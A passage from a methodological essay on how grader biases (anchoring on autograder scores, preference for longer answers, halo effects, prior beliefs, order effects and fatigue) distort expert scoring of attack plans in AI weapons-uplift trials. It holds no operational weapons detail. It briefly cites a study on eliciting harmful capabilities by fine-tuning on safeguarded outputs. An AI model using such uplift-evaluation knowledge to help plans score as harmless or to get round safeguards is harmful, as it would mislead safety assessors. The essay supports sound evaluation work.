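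Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. This is compatible with the result from the teachers' experiment, where every proposed mark was wrong and any reliance on it counted as an error. Radiologists lose useful information when they ignore a good prediction. A specialist could avoid both errors by identifying which of an autograder's marks were wrong, but would have to assess each answer first, so the autograder would save little time.

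Two studies examined how people check labels suggested by AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a language model's suggestions anchored crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, though the paper leaves open whether experts would be less affected. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who liked AI less corrected more of its errors. The accuracy of the first few suggestions made no difference to how people treated later ones, so showing graders some early mistakes may not make them more careful.

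A warning about AI errors may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of people who received one later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 percent of those who weren't warned. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI had been wrong did not differ significantly. Having specialists record their own scores before they see the autograder's is safer than relying on a warning.

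*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave an autograder a random score presented as a real earlier one, and concluded that such scores compromise its independence. An autograder that checks specialists' work, as in OpenAI's trial, should therefore not see their scores.

Marked examples can also shift an autograder's scores. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an autograder using only a marking scheme gave essays an average of 53.6, below the human average of 66.3. With five marked examples, its average rose to 64.0, but the standard deviation of its marks fell from 9.8 to 4.3. According to the paper, an AI can learn the usual range of marks without learning to tell good essays from bad ones.

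### Longer answers

In one study, practising lawyers' preferences changed sharply when the length of the answers changed. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to assess a language model's answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed the model to write at three levels of quality. When lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs.

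To separate length from quality, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again. The researchers kept the excellent answer and replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent.

Yang and colleagues estimated the role of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, half of the fall, or 13.3 percentage points, is linked to length. The excellent answers originally beat chance by 20.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points, about a third of their advantage, for everything else. That share is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 6 to 56 percent. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so the lawyers were not necessarily wrong to prefer them.

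Human graders don't favour length in every setting. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that two language models seldom gave long answers low scores, while human graders showed no such pattern. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the strength of people's preference for longer answers varied by language and was greatest in Hindi, where people judging relevance chose the longer answer 85.6 percent of the time.

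Autograders also differ in how much they favour long answers. According to *PRIMEAPE*, some favoured them considerably more than people did, and others slightly less. When people rated two answers as equal but the autograder did not, it chose the longer one 68.7 percent of the time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 0.59 rubric points. Organisers who use an autograder to check for human bias towards length therefore need to test that autograder for the same bias first.

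Tone and technical vocabulary are harder to study than length, and none of these experiments varied either one on its own. A direct test would give graders two versions of the same plan, one confident and one hesitant, with identical facts and steps. Any difference in the accuracy score would then be bias, but a difference in the estimated chance of success might not be, because hesitancy may be a sign that the writer would struggle to carry out the plan.

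### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a good overall impression, or one good feature, raises scores on unrelated criteria. A grader who likes a clear account of one stage may be more lenient about factual errors in the next. Unlike severity, the effect depends on the answer, and it can produce differential bias if AI-assisted plans make better impressions.

A grader's impression of one piece of work can also affect how they score another. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) describes a teacher's past experience with a student influencing later marks. If a weapons grader reads all of one participant's answers in a row, a strong first answer may raise the scores of the rest. Grading everyone's answers to one task before starting the next would reduce this effect.

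A halo is hard to detect from scores alone. In *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three biology experts rated research plans from several AI systems without knowing which system had written each plan. They scored the plans on seven criteria, including clarity, feasibility and biological plausibility, and one system did best on most of them. That system's plans may have been better, or they may only have been clearer, which could have raised their scores on the other criteria. Changing only the clarity of a plan and asking experts to rate its plausibility would help distinguish these explanations.

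Language models also show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when a model scored different aspects of an essay all at once, a common impression influenced the scores. Asking for each score in a separate request cut the effect by half. It is still unknown whether the effect is larger in models than in trained human graders.

Asking human graders for one score at a time would probably help less than it does with a model, because they remember the plan. Organisers could instead give different criteria to different specialists. The Amazon study partly did this by using separate technical and operational graders, although each grader still saw several stages by the same writer.

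### When detail deserves credit

Graders are right to give clear, detailed plans a higher actionability score, because that score is meant to capture how much more a novice can do with complete instructions than with a vague outline. If AI helps people write such instructions, the higher score reflects real uplift. But clarity and detail do not justify a higher accuracy score, or any credit for text that adds no usable information.

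Some evidence suggests that a good rubric can reward content without rewarding length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six autograders gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one group of AI writers produced answers 2.3 times as long as another group's, and the two groups' average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. The paper concludes that longer answers to a given question scored higher because they met more of the rubric's criteria. *DEER* (2025) also found little association between length and score across 800 AI-written reports.

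Other rubrics do seem to reward length. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), longer answers generally scored higher, and the paper suggests that they had more chances to include the right keywords. Padding is less likely to satisfy a rubric item that requires the plan to explain how to complete a step than one that only requires it to mention the step.

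Graders who prefer detailed answers can also seem accurate when detailed answers are usually correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judged answers about images. The more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of the original cases, and the models judged more than 65 percent of all cases correctly. When the researchers made the more informative answer wrong in half the cases, accuracy fell to just above chance. A chatbot can easily supply detailed but false instructions, so graders who did well on human-written plans might do worse on AI-assisted ones.

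### Separating content from presentation

Organisers can ask graders to score the facts first, lock those scores and then score usability. This keeps an opinion about usability from changing the accuracy score, but the grader has already read the prose, so the quality of the writing can still affect the first score. In a stricter version, one specialist lists the plan's factual claims in plain words and a second specialist scores only that list. The first specialist might unintentionally repair a vague claim, so organisers would need to check a sample of the lists against the original plans.

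Graders could also score each step independently, reading the same step from many plans before moving on to the next. This makes it harder to form an impression of any one plan. But some errors appear only when steps are read together, such as a later step that needs something an earlier one never provided, so a different specialist would have to read the whole plan and check that the steps fit.

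Matching length across conditions would remove the most obvious difference in presentation, but a strict word limit, like disguising AI text, could cut useful detail. Comparing only plans of similar length could mean comparing dissimilar people, because a short AI-assisted plan may come from someone who made little use of the model, and a long internet-only plan from someone unusually diligent.

Researchers can also adjust for length statistically. Suppose AI-assisted plans average 1 point higher and 500 words longer than internet-only plans, and within each condition every extra 500 words goes with an extra point. Adjusting for length then reduces the estimated effect of AI to zero. That is correct if the extra words are padding, but if they describe steps missing from the internet-only plans, the adjustment has removed the help the trial was meant to measure.

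The adjustment may also rely on a misleading pattern. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, longer answers to a question scored higher, but wordier writers did not. Using the first pattern to adjust the comparison between writers would have unfairly lowered the wordier group's scores. Organisers should therefore report the result with and without adjustment, and have specialists check how much of the extra text in a sample of the longer plans would help someone act.

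Detailed rubrics are not a complete solution. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study used rubrics for some tasks and compared pairs of answers for others. Average rubric scores barely reproduced the intended order of quality (rank correlation 0.15), while the comparisons reproduced it closely (0.91). These rubrics may have missed real differences in quality. But the better answers were nearly always longer, so the comparisons may also have done well partly because the lawyers favoured length.

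### A fluent plan with a fatal error

The choice of scoring rule matters most when a well-written plan contains an early mistake that would make everything after it fail. In this invented example, the five stages of a fluent plan deserve 9, 0, 9, 9 and 8 points out of 10, and the second stage contains the fatal error. A plainer plan has no fatal error, and its stages deserve 6, 5, 5, 6 and 5. The table converts all totals to a 10-point scale and includes the results if a grader misses the error and gives the second stage 8 points.

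| Scoring rule | Fluent plan, error noticed | Fluent plan, error missed | Plain plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic score for the whole plan | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Points added across all stages | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Credit stops at the first fatal error | 1.8 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

On the holistic scale, the grader notices the error but still gives the plan a high score because the rest of it is impressive. Adding up points for each stage gives almost the same result, because four good stages outweigh one failure. Only the third rule ranks the plain plan higher, and that ranking is correct if nobody would notice and fix the mistake.

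The third rule does not help a grader who has missed the error, but it makes the mistake easier to detect. If one grader notices the error and another misses it, their scores differ by 6.8 points under this rule and by 1.6 when points are added. Only the 6.8-point gap would trigger an extra review under the Amazon study's three-point rule.

Stopping credit at the mistake can also understate danger. Someone following the fluent plan might notice the mistake, ask a chatbot about it and continue with the three sound stages that follow. The OpenAI and Beam rubrics both applied the rule to only part of the score. A panel could instead record both totals and have a specialist judge how likely a novice would be to find and fix the error. The panel would then look more closely at a plan that scores 7.0 by one rule and 1.8 by the other before deciding that it was harmless.

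## Surveys and split panels that show what graders already believed

Graders have prior beliefs about weapons and AI even when they don't know the condition, haven't seen anyone else's score and aren't swayed by fluent prose. Two such graders can read the same plan with equal care and give very different estimates of its chance of success.

### How widely specialists differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. That rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after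 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Specialists can therefore start grading with opinions of AI that are well out of date.

A median doesn't show how far individuals differ. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the same institute's later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median estimate for a similar event was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

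Experts on AI also disagree about its dangers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' estimates of existential risk from AI with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. For the models, the same range was 3.5 to 15.8 percent. A panel of autograders might therefore agree more closely than a panel of specialists without being any more accurate.

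Specialists also disagree about which AI systems matter most. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes an expert workshop where some participants stressed that general-purpose chatbots could help many more people. Others focused on specialised biological tools, which could extend what skilled people can do. A grader from the second group may expect little from a novice with a chatbot.

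A specialist's estimate of the annual risk is only a rough guide to how they would grade a plan. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, splits the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker into six quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how many would be stopped. A specialist who thinks the laboratory work is easy but that almost nobody would attempt it can arrive at the same annual risk as one who thinks the work is hard but that many would try. The two would grade plans very differently, because grading assumes that the writer has already decided to attack.

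Organisers also can't reliably infer a specialist's prior beliefs from their field. Before the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came out, the median virologist in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 30 percent of novices with only the internet would complete the core tasks, and 40 percent of those who also had language models. The superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent, and the trial found 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but organisers who assumed that laboratory specialists would be the most sceptical about amateurs would have been wrong about this group.

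### Two panels and the same biological plans

The clearest sign of a split within a weapons evaluation comes from the Amazon study. Gupta and colleagues based each verdict on the lower of the two panels' average estimates, and the table gives both averages for AI-assisted plans.

| Outcome | Technical graders | Operational graders | Threshold | Result with lower figure | Result with higher figure |
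|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release | 11% | 23% | 55% | Below | Below |
| Chemical mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% | Above | Above |
| Biological release | 7% | 25% | 26% | Below | Below |
| Biological mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% | Below | Above |
| Radiological release | 23% | 25% | 7% | Above | Above |
| Radiological mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 2% | Above | Above |
| Delivery of nuclear material | 8% | 14% | 17% | Below | Below |

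The choice of panel changed one of the seven results, the one for biological mass casualties. Averaging the two panels would have given 11.1 percent, also well above the threshold. The study's overall conclusion about biology would have stayed the same, because AI access produced no material uplift and both panels put the chance of release below its threshold, though the operational graders' estimate of 25 percent was only one point below it.

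The 4 percent threshold was itself a judgement. None of the 89 biological plots in the historical records caused 100 or more casualties, so Gupta and colleagues set an upper bound using the four that caused at least ten.

Both panels judged the plan "in its entirety", so they gave two estimates of the same thing. Taking the lower figure means trusting whichever panel is more sceptical, which makes false alarms less likely and missed dangers more likely. One argument for the lower figure is that an attack has to work both scientifically and operationally, so a plan should convince both panels. But even if each panel had judged only its own half of the plan, the natural calculation would have been to multiply the two chances, not to take the lower one.

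The panels' different expertise could explain the gap in biology. A microbiologist may spot a mistake that ruins the plan, while a former police officer may assume that the science works. The earlier questions, which differed between the panels, could also have contributed. Both panels received the same wording for the final estimates, but by then the technical graders had spent their time on scientific errors and the operational graders on whether security forces would step in.

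Some of the figures look more like prior belief. The operational graders' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties hardly changed across weapon types, at 19 percent for chemical plans, 19.6 for biological and 21 for radiological, while the technical figures ranged from 2.6 to 21. Many of the same operational graders worked across these domains, so they may have been reporting a general view of how often a determined attacker succeeds. But the scenarios were also quite similar in security terms, so nearly equal estimates could be correct. The technical figures are no easier to interpret, because different technical panels graded the biological and radiological plans.

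Even on radiological plans, the panels disagreed about which group of plans was more dangerous. Their averages matched only after the researchers combined the groups. Technical graders gave plans written with AI from the start a 26 percent chance of causing mass casualties, and revised plans a 16 percent chance. Operational graders gave them 20 and 23 percent, respectively.

Organisers could investigate such a gap by asking both panels to estimate the chances again, assuming that all the science in the plan works. If the technical panel's estimates rise to match the operational panel's, doubts about the science explain the difference. If the gap remains, the panels disagree about something else, such as the police or the attacker's persistence.

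### The same evidence, different estimates

Bayes' rule describes how a person should combine a prior belief with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The prior odds are multiplied by a factor that expresses how strongly the evidence points one way:

*odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence*

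Suppose a sceptical grader thinks that 1 percent of such plans would succeed and an alarmed grader thinks that 15 percent would. Both judge that one plan's quality triples its odds of success. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a chance of 3/102, or 2.9 percent. The alarmed grader's odds rise from 15:85 to 45:85, which is a chance of 45/130, or 34.6 percent. The table adds a stronger plan and a case where the graders also disagree about the evidence.

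| | Sceptical grader | Alarmed grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 1% | 15% |
| Both think the plan triples the odds | 2.9% | 34.6% |
| Both think the plan multiplies the odds by 6 | 5.7% | 51.4% |
| The sceptic multiplies by 1.5 and the alarmed grader by 6 | 1.5% | 51.4% |

In the second row, the two graders read the plan in the same way but fall on opposite sides of a 4 percent threshold. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, a review of research on how people judge evidence, MacCoun (1998) explains that a Bayesian can defend such a difference if each person assesses the evidence soundly, though philosophers and statisticians still argue about personal priors. But the two graders can't both be right about how often such plans succeed.

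Graders' priors can also change the measured effect of AI. Suppose internet-only plans triple a grader's prior odds and AI-assisted plans multiply them by six. The sceptic's estimate rises by 2.8 percentage points between the two conditions, and the alarmed grader's by 16.8. The Amazon study required a gain of at least 10 points on its percentage scales, so only the alarmed grader's gain would meet that threshold. On a scale like this, subtracting one condition from the other doesn't simply cancel out a grader's general pessimism.

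To show a gain of 10 points, a panel that starts from the 2.6 percent that the technical graders gave biological plans would have to multiply the odds by 5.4, while a panel that starts from 19.6 percent would have to multiply them by only 1.7. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing odds as well as percentages. In the invented example, both graders report that AI doubled the odds.

MacCoun describes another defensible reason for disagreement over yes-or-no decisions. Someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should call a plan dangerous once its chance of success passes 10 percent, while someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should wait until 50 percent. If a rubric asks whether a plan is "dangerous", the answers will mix the graders' estimates with their values. Asking graders for a probability and letting the developer set the cut-off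 separates the two.

### When belief changes how people read the evidence

The last row of the table shows confirmation bias. The sceptic now judges the plan to be weaker because they already thought success was unlikely, and the alarmed grader judges it to be stronger because they already thought success was likely. Each grader's prior then counts twice, once as a starting point and again in how they read the evidence.

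Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, showed this effect in scientific reviewing. He sent a paper on whether rewards reduce children's interest in an activity to 75 reviewers for a journal that favoured behaviourist methods, and 67 responded. Every version had the same methods section, but the results supported the behaviourist view, contradicted it or were left out. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results supported the behaviourist view, 2.4 when they contradicted it and 3.4 when there were no results.

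The paper also accidentally gave a number of children that could not be divided into the groups described. Only 25 percent of reviewers noticed this error when they liked the results, compared with 71 percent when they didn't. Each group had only about a dozen reviewers, and Mahoney inferred their beliefs from their connection with the journal instead of asking them. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports a similar pattern in a larger trial, where 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals found more errors in a paper reporting no difference than in an otherwise identical paper reporting a positive result.

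This kind of bias would be hard to catch in weapons grading. A grader who expects novices to fail may search an implausible plan more thoroughly and find real errors that a more alarmed grader would miss. A second specialist who checked those criticisms would agree with them, because the bias would be in how thoroughly the first grader searched. Giving graders the same list of points to check in every plan would reduce it.

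Koehler's 1993 experiments, as MacCoun describes them, provide stronger evidence that belief is the cause. In the first, he gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies. They rated studies more favourably when these matched their new belief, and the effect was larger when the belief was strong. In the second, experts on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception showed the same bias, and it was stronger among the sceptics than among the parapsychologists.

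Scientific training does not seem to protect much against prior beliefs either. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. Unlike undergraduates, however, graduate students and faculty could recognise weak experimental results. Expertise may make graders better at spotting flaws but also more attached to their theories.

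Forensic examiners do work closer to grading, because they have to judge one piece of evidence without being influenced by the rest of the case. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

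Some crime laboratories therefore withhold information that an examiner doesn't need for the comparison. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes a persistent objection that context helps examiners reach more accurate decisions, since a confession, for example, is evidence of guilt. But in the statistical model in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to declare a match more readily. The court may also count the confession twice, once through the examiner's decision and once when it hears about the confession separately.

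A developer can make the same mistake with a grader's estimate. Righetti's model, for example, already includes the chance that the authorities stop an attacker. If graders lower a plan's score because they expect the police to intervene, and an analyst then puts that score into the model, the result counts the chance of police intervention twice. Graders need to know the scale of the intended attack to judge whether a method would be enough, but technical graders may not need to know anything about the police.

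### Three psychiatrists with different standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of how specialists disagree about AI answers. After practising with the rubric together for 90 minutes, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented mental health questions on eight criteria, from 1 to 5. They knew the answers came from AI, but not which of four models had written each one.

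Graders agreed poorly on every criterion, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. Across all ratings, only about 27 percent of the variation came from differences between the answers. Graders disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects, including suicide and hallucinations.

Much of the disagreement was in one direction. One psychiatrist scored higher than another in 52 percent of comparisons and lower in 15 percent. The gap was largest on whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave an answer a 4 on this criterion, the stricter one gave it a 2 in 96 percent of cases.

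Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different standards. The stricter one gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues say that the psychiatrists' prior views on whether and how to use AI in mental health partly shaped these standards, and that much of the disagreement is a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove.

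That conclusion may be too strong for this criterion. A rubric could separate whether the answer says it comes from an AI, which is a fact, from whether it needs to say so, which is a matter of opinion. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first. The study also had no answers written by people, so it can't show how much of the strictness was specific to AI and how much the same psychiatrist would have applied to a colleague's answers.

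The size of the disagreement also depended on the model. On the criterion about AI's limits, the psychiatrists' scores for GPT-5 differed from their average by 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4. If graders' strictness varies by model, a correction that assumes each grader is equally strict with every model won't account for that variation, and a comparison between two models can depend on who is on the panel.

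Weapons graders may agree with each other more than psychiatrists do, since chemistry leaves less room for competing schools of thought than therapy does. This advantage doesn't extend to estimates of a whole plan's chance of success. Those estimates depend on a long chain of uncertain events, and MacCoun cites evidence that personal sentiment influences jurors most when the evidence is ambiguous.

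### Recording beliefs before grading

Organisers could measure prior beliefs with a short questionnaire. They could ask each grader how many of 100 novices would produce a workable plan using only the internet, how many would do so with a chatbot, and how often the grader uses language models. The first answer would help explain how strictly a grader scores, and the difference between the first two would show which graders might treat suspected AI work differently.

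No published weapons evaluation appears to have measured its graders' beliefs about AI. The reports on the OpenAI, RAND, Amazon and Beam trials describe the graders' expertise in varying detail, but include no such measure. The closest equivalent is the survey by Parry and colleagues, which recorded specialists' beliefs before they learned the results of the laboratory trial. Those specialists were forecasting the results and did not grade anyone's work.

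Recording graders' beliefs before they read a plan could let researchers tell whether graders disagree because of their priors or because they read the plan differently. For a grader who starts at 15 percent and reports 34.6 percent after reading, the odds have tripled, and that ratio of 3 measures how strong the grader found the plan. If sceptical and alarmed graders have similar ratios for the same plans, their disagreement comes mainly from their priors. If the sceptics' ratios are consistently lower, confirmation bias is a likely explanation, though the sceptics may know something the others don't.

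Organisers should ask specialists about chatbots at recruitment, weeks before grading, because asking just beforehand would encourage them to look for signs of AI. Organisers should also keep the answers private, because MacCoun suggests that people may be especially reluctant to reconsider a position they have taken in public. Writing a belief down does not remove the bias. In an experiment described in Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people stated what they expected a study to find before reading it, and still rated its methods more highly when it confirmed their expectation.

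Small panels limit what a questionnaire can reveal. With 12 graders, as in the Amazon study's biological panel, the correlation between belief and average score would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, but a weaker correlation could still change a verdict. Researchers could combine the results of several trials if they used the same questionnaire in each.

### Choosing the panel and the questions

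A few graders with unusual beliefs can greatly change a panel's average. Suppose 11 sceptics give a plan 2.9 percent and one alarmed grader gives it 34.6 percent. The average is 5.5 percent, above a 4 percent threshold, although 11 of the 12 graders put the plan below it. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives 3.7 percent, and the median is 2.9 percent. The median limits the influence of one extreme grader, but it also hides the warning of a specialist who may have noticed something important.

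Balancing the panel between sceptics and alarmed graders stops the organisers from deciding the result through their choice of recruits, but it doesn't make the result correct. An equal mix of the graders in this example gives an average of 18.8 percent, and the truth may not lie halfway between the two camps. Equal numbers may not cancel confirmation bias either, since Koehler found more of it on one side than the other.

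Choosing only graders with moderate views might reduce the bias. According to MacCoun, researchers have found it reliably among people with extreme attitudes but have had difficulty reproducing it among moderates. However, this would exclude some specialists who hold strong views because they know the subject best. It is safer to have one sceptical and one alarmed grader read every plan, so that neither condition ends up with more than its share of sceptics.

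Organisers could also give everybody the same background information. Estimates of outbreak risk covered a much narrower range after Parry and colleagues' respondents learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The survey can't show whether the results or the other forecasts narrowed the range, and graders who see one another's estimates may anchor on them. Sharing published evidence is less risky, as long as it excludes the figures behind the study's threshold.

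Grading facts separately from probabilities limits how much of the score depends on belief. One grader could judge whether each step is correct and complete, and another could estimate the chance of success from those findings. Righetti's six quantities take this further, because readers can use them to see which assumption two people disagree about. Belief can still affect the factual scores, however. In Mahoney's study, it changed reviewers' ratings by nearly a third of the scale, even though they were judging methods and not the truth of the results.

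Telling graders to be fair is unlikely to help. MacCoun describes a 1985 experiment in which an instruction to be unbiased had no effect, but asking people how they would have judged a study with the opposite result removed the bias. A grader about to reject a step could similarly ask whether the same objection would seem serious in a plan that looked likely to succeed. This would take a few minutes per plan, but nobody seems to have tested it on weapons graders.

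Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the scores of specialists with different philosophies can produce a number that none of them would defend. A developer still has to make one decision, so it should choose the rule for combining panels before grading starts. It can then publish each panel's figures, as the Amazon study did, along with the verdict that the lower, average and higher estimates would each lead to. If that study had also recorded graders' prior beliefs, readers could have compared sceptical and alarmed graders within each panel, where expertise would differ less than it does between panels.

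## Grading records that show order effects, drift and fatigue

A questionnaire at recruitment records what graders believe before they start, but their standards may change as they work through the plans. Scores then depend partly on when a grader reads each plan, which is called an order effect. Examples include drift and contrast, where a strong answer makes the next one look weaker. Universities and testing organisations have much more evidence on these effects than weapons evaluators do, because they store huge numbers of marks.

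### Ten million marks from one university

The largest archive comes from the University of Michigan. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied coursework that people had graded between 2014 and 2022 in Canvas, an online system for submitting and marking assignments. About 10 million records remained after they removed unsuitable ones, such as those from pass/fail assignments. They compared marks by position in each grader's queue, adjusting for factors including differences between graders and students' earlier grades.

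Work graded roughly 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. Graders' comments on the later work were also more negative, by 0.13 standard deviations, and less polite, by 0.08. If scores for weapons plans have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same drop would be 0.4 points, or about 0.008 points per plan.

Canvas lists students by surname by default, but marks fell later in the queue even when the order had little to do with surnames. When graders worked from Z to A, the students with early surnames were the ones who lost marks. The drop therefore does not seem to come simply from differences between students with early and late surnames.

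But Canvas had no option to shuffle the work, so graders who did not grade alphabetically had usually moved around the list by hand. They may have left the weakest or most difficult work until last. Pei and colleagues also based each submission's place in the grading order on the last time the grader changed its mark, so work marked early and reconsidered later would count as late.

This timing rule makes one finding especially hard to interpret. Students whose work came late in the queue were slightly more likely to ask for a regrade, which Pei and colleagues took as a sign of less accurate grading. But if a grader changed a mark after a request, the work would move to the back of the queue in the data, so some requests may have caused the late position.

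Lower marks don't prove that grading got worse, because a grader who has seen the same mistake 40 times may have become better at spotting it. Some smaller studies that Pei and colleagues cite found no significant link between position and score, and in one online experiment the effect of position varied from item to item.

### Timed shifts at a testing organisation

Telling fatigue apart from learning requires answers with known correct scores. ETS, which makes the TOEFL test of English, has such answers. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules that differed in the length of the working day and in how long raters spent on one task without stopping. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks, and 5,446 of these already had an agreed score.

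Raters with shorter days or shorter sessions were more accurate and consistent on average, and more productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. Accuracy was high overall, and long hours made scoring only somewhat worse.

This is better evidence of fatigue than the Canvas archive, because the schedules differed by design and the researchers could check scores against agreed scores. But two hours may be too long for weapons graders, because a weapons plan has several technical stages and may contain an unusual idea that the grader has to think through, whereas a spoken answer in a language test is short and familiar to its raters.

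### The dispute over tired judges

The best-known study of order effects, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 parole rulings that eight experienced judges in Israel made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end.

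Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Consistent with this, favourable rulings took longer, averaging 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. But the explanation holds only if weaker cases did not tend to come later in a session.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

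Glöckner also showed that a similar pattern can appear even when cases arrive in random order. He simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake, but who avoids starting a case that would overrun the session. Because favourable rulings take longer, fewer of them fit in just before a break. With five minutes left, the judge could start only 12 percent of the favourable cases but 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. The simulated approval rate fell about as steeply as the real one.

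The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Without that assumption, the approval rate fell by only about 15 percent. This smaller fall appeared only when Glöckner left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph, and assumed a slight correlation between successive rulings.

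The size of the original effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that it equals almost 2 standard deviations, whereas a study in 23 laboratories found that mental depletion had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Lakens, in *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, argues that no plausible psychological effect is strong enough to produce the pattern.

Two of the original researchers later joined a new study of the same parole system, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 804 newly collected rulings and found a smaller decline, from about 60 percent to about 30. Its tests suggested that neither the lawyers nor the way judges managed their time was the main cause. Some of the decline is probably real, but the first study seems to have greatly overstated it.

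The two papers also explain the order of cases differently. According to the 2011 paper, it depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues (2025) cite officials who said the prison service had set it randomly, although late vans sometimes changed it. An archive records the order of decisions but often not the reason for it. If the reason is related to the quality of the cases, data on rulings and times alone cannot fully separate the effects of fatigue from those of ordering.

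*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, had better safeguards. Software set the order of loan applications, so officers could not choose which came next. The researchers also checked whether repayment rates varied with the time of the decision, which would have suggested that riskier applications arrived at certain hours. Organisers of a weapons evaluation can copy the first safeguard but not the second, because nobody will learn which plans would have worked.

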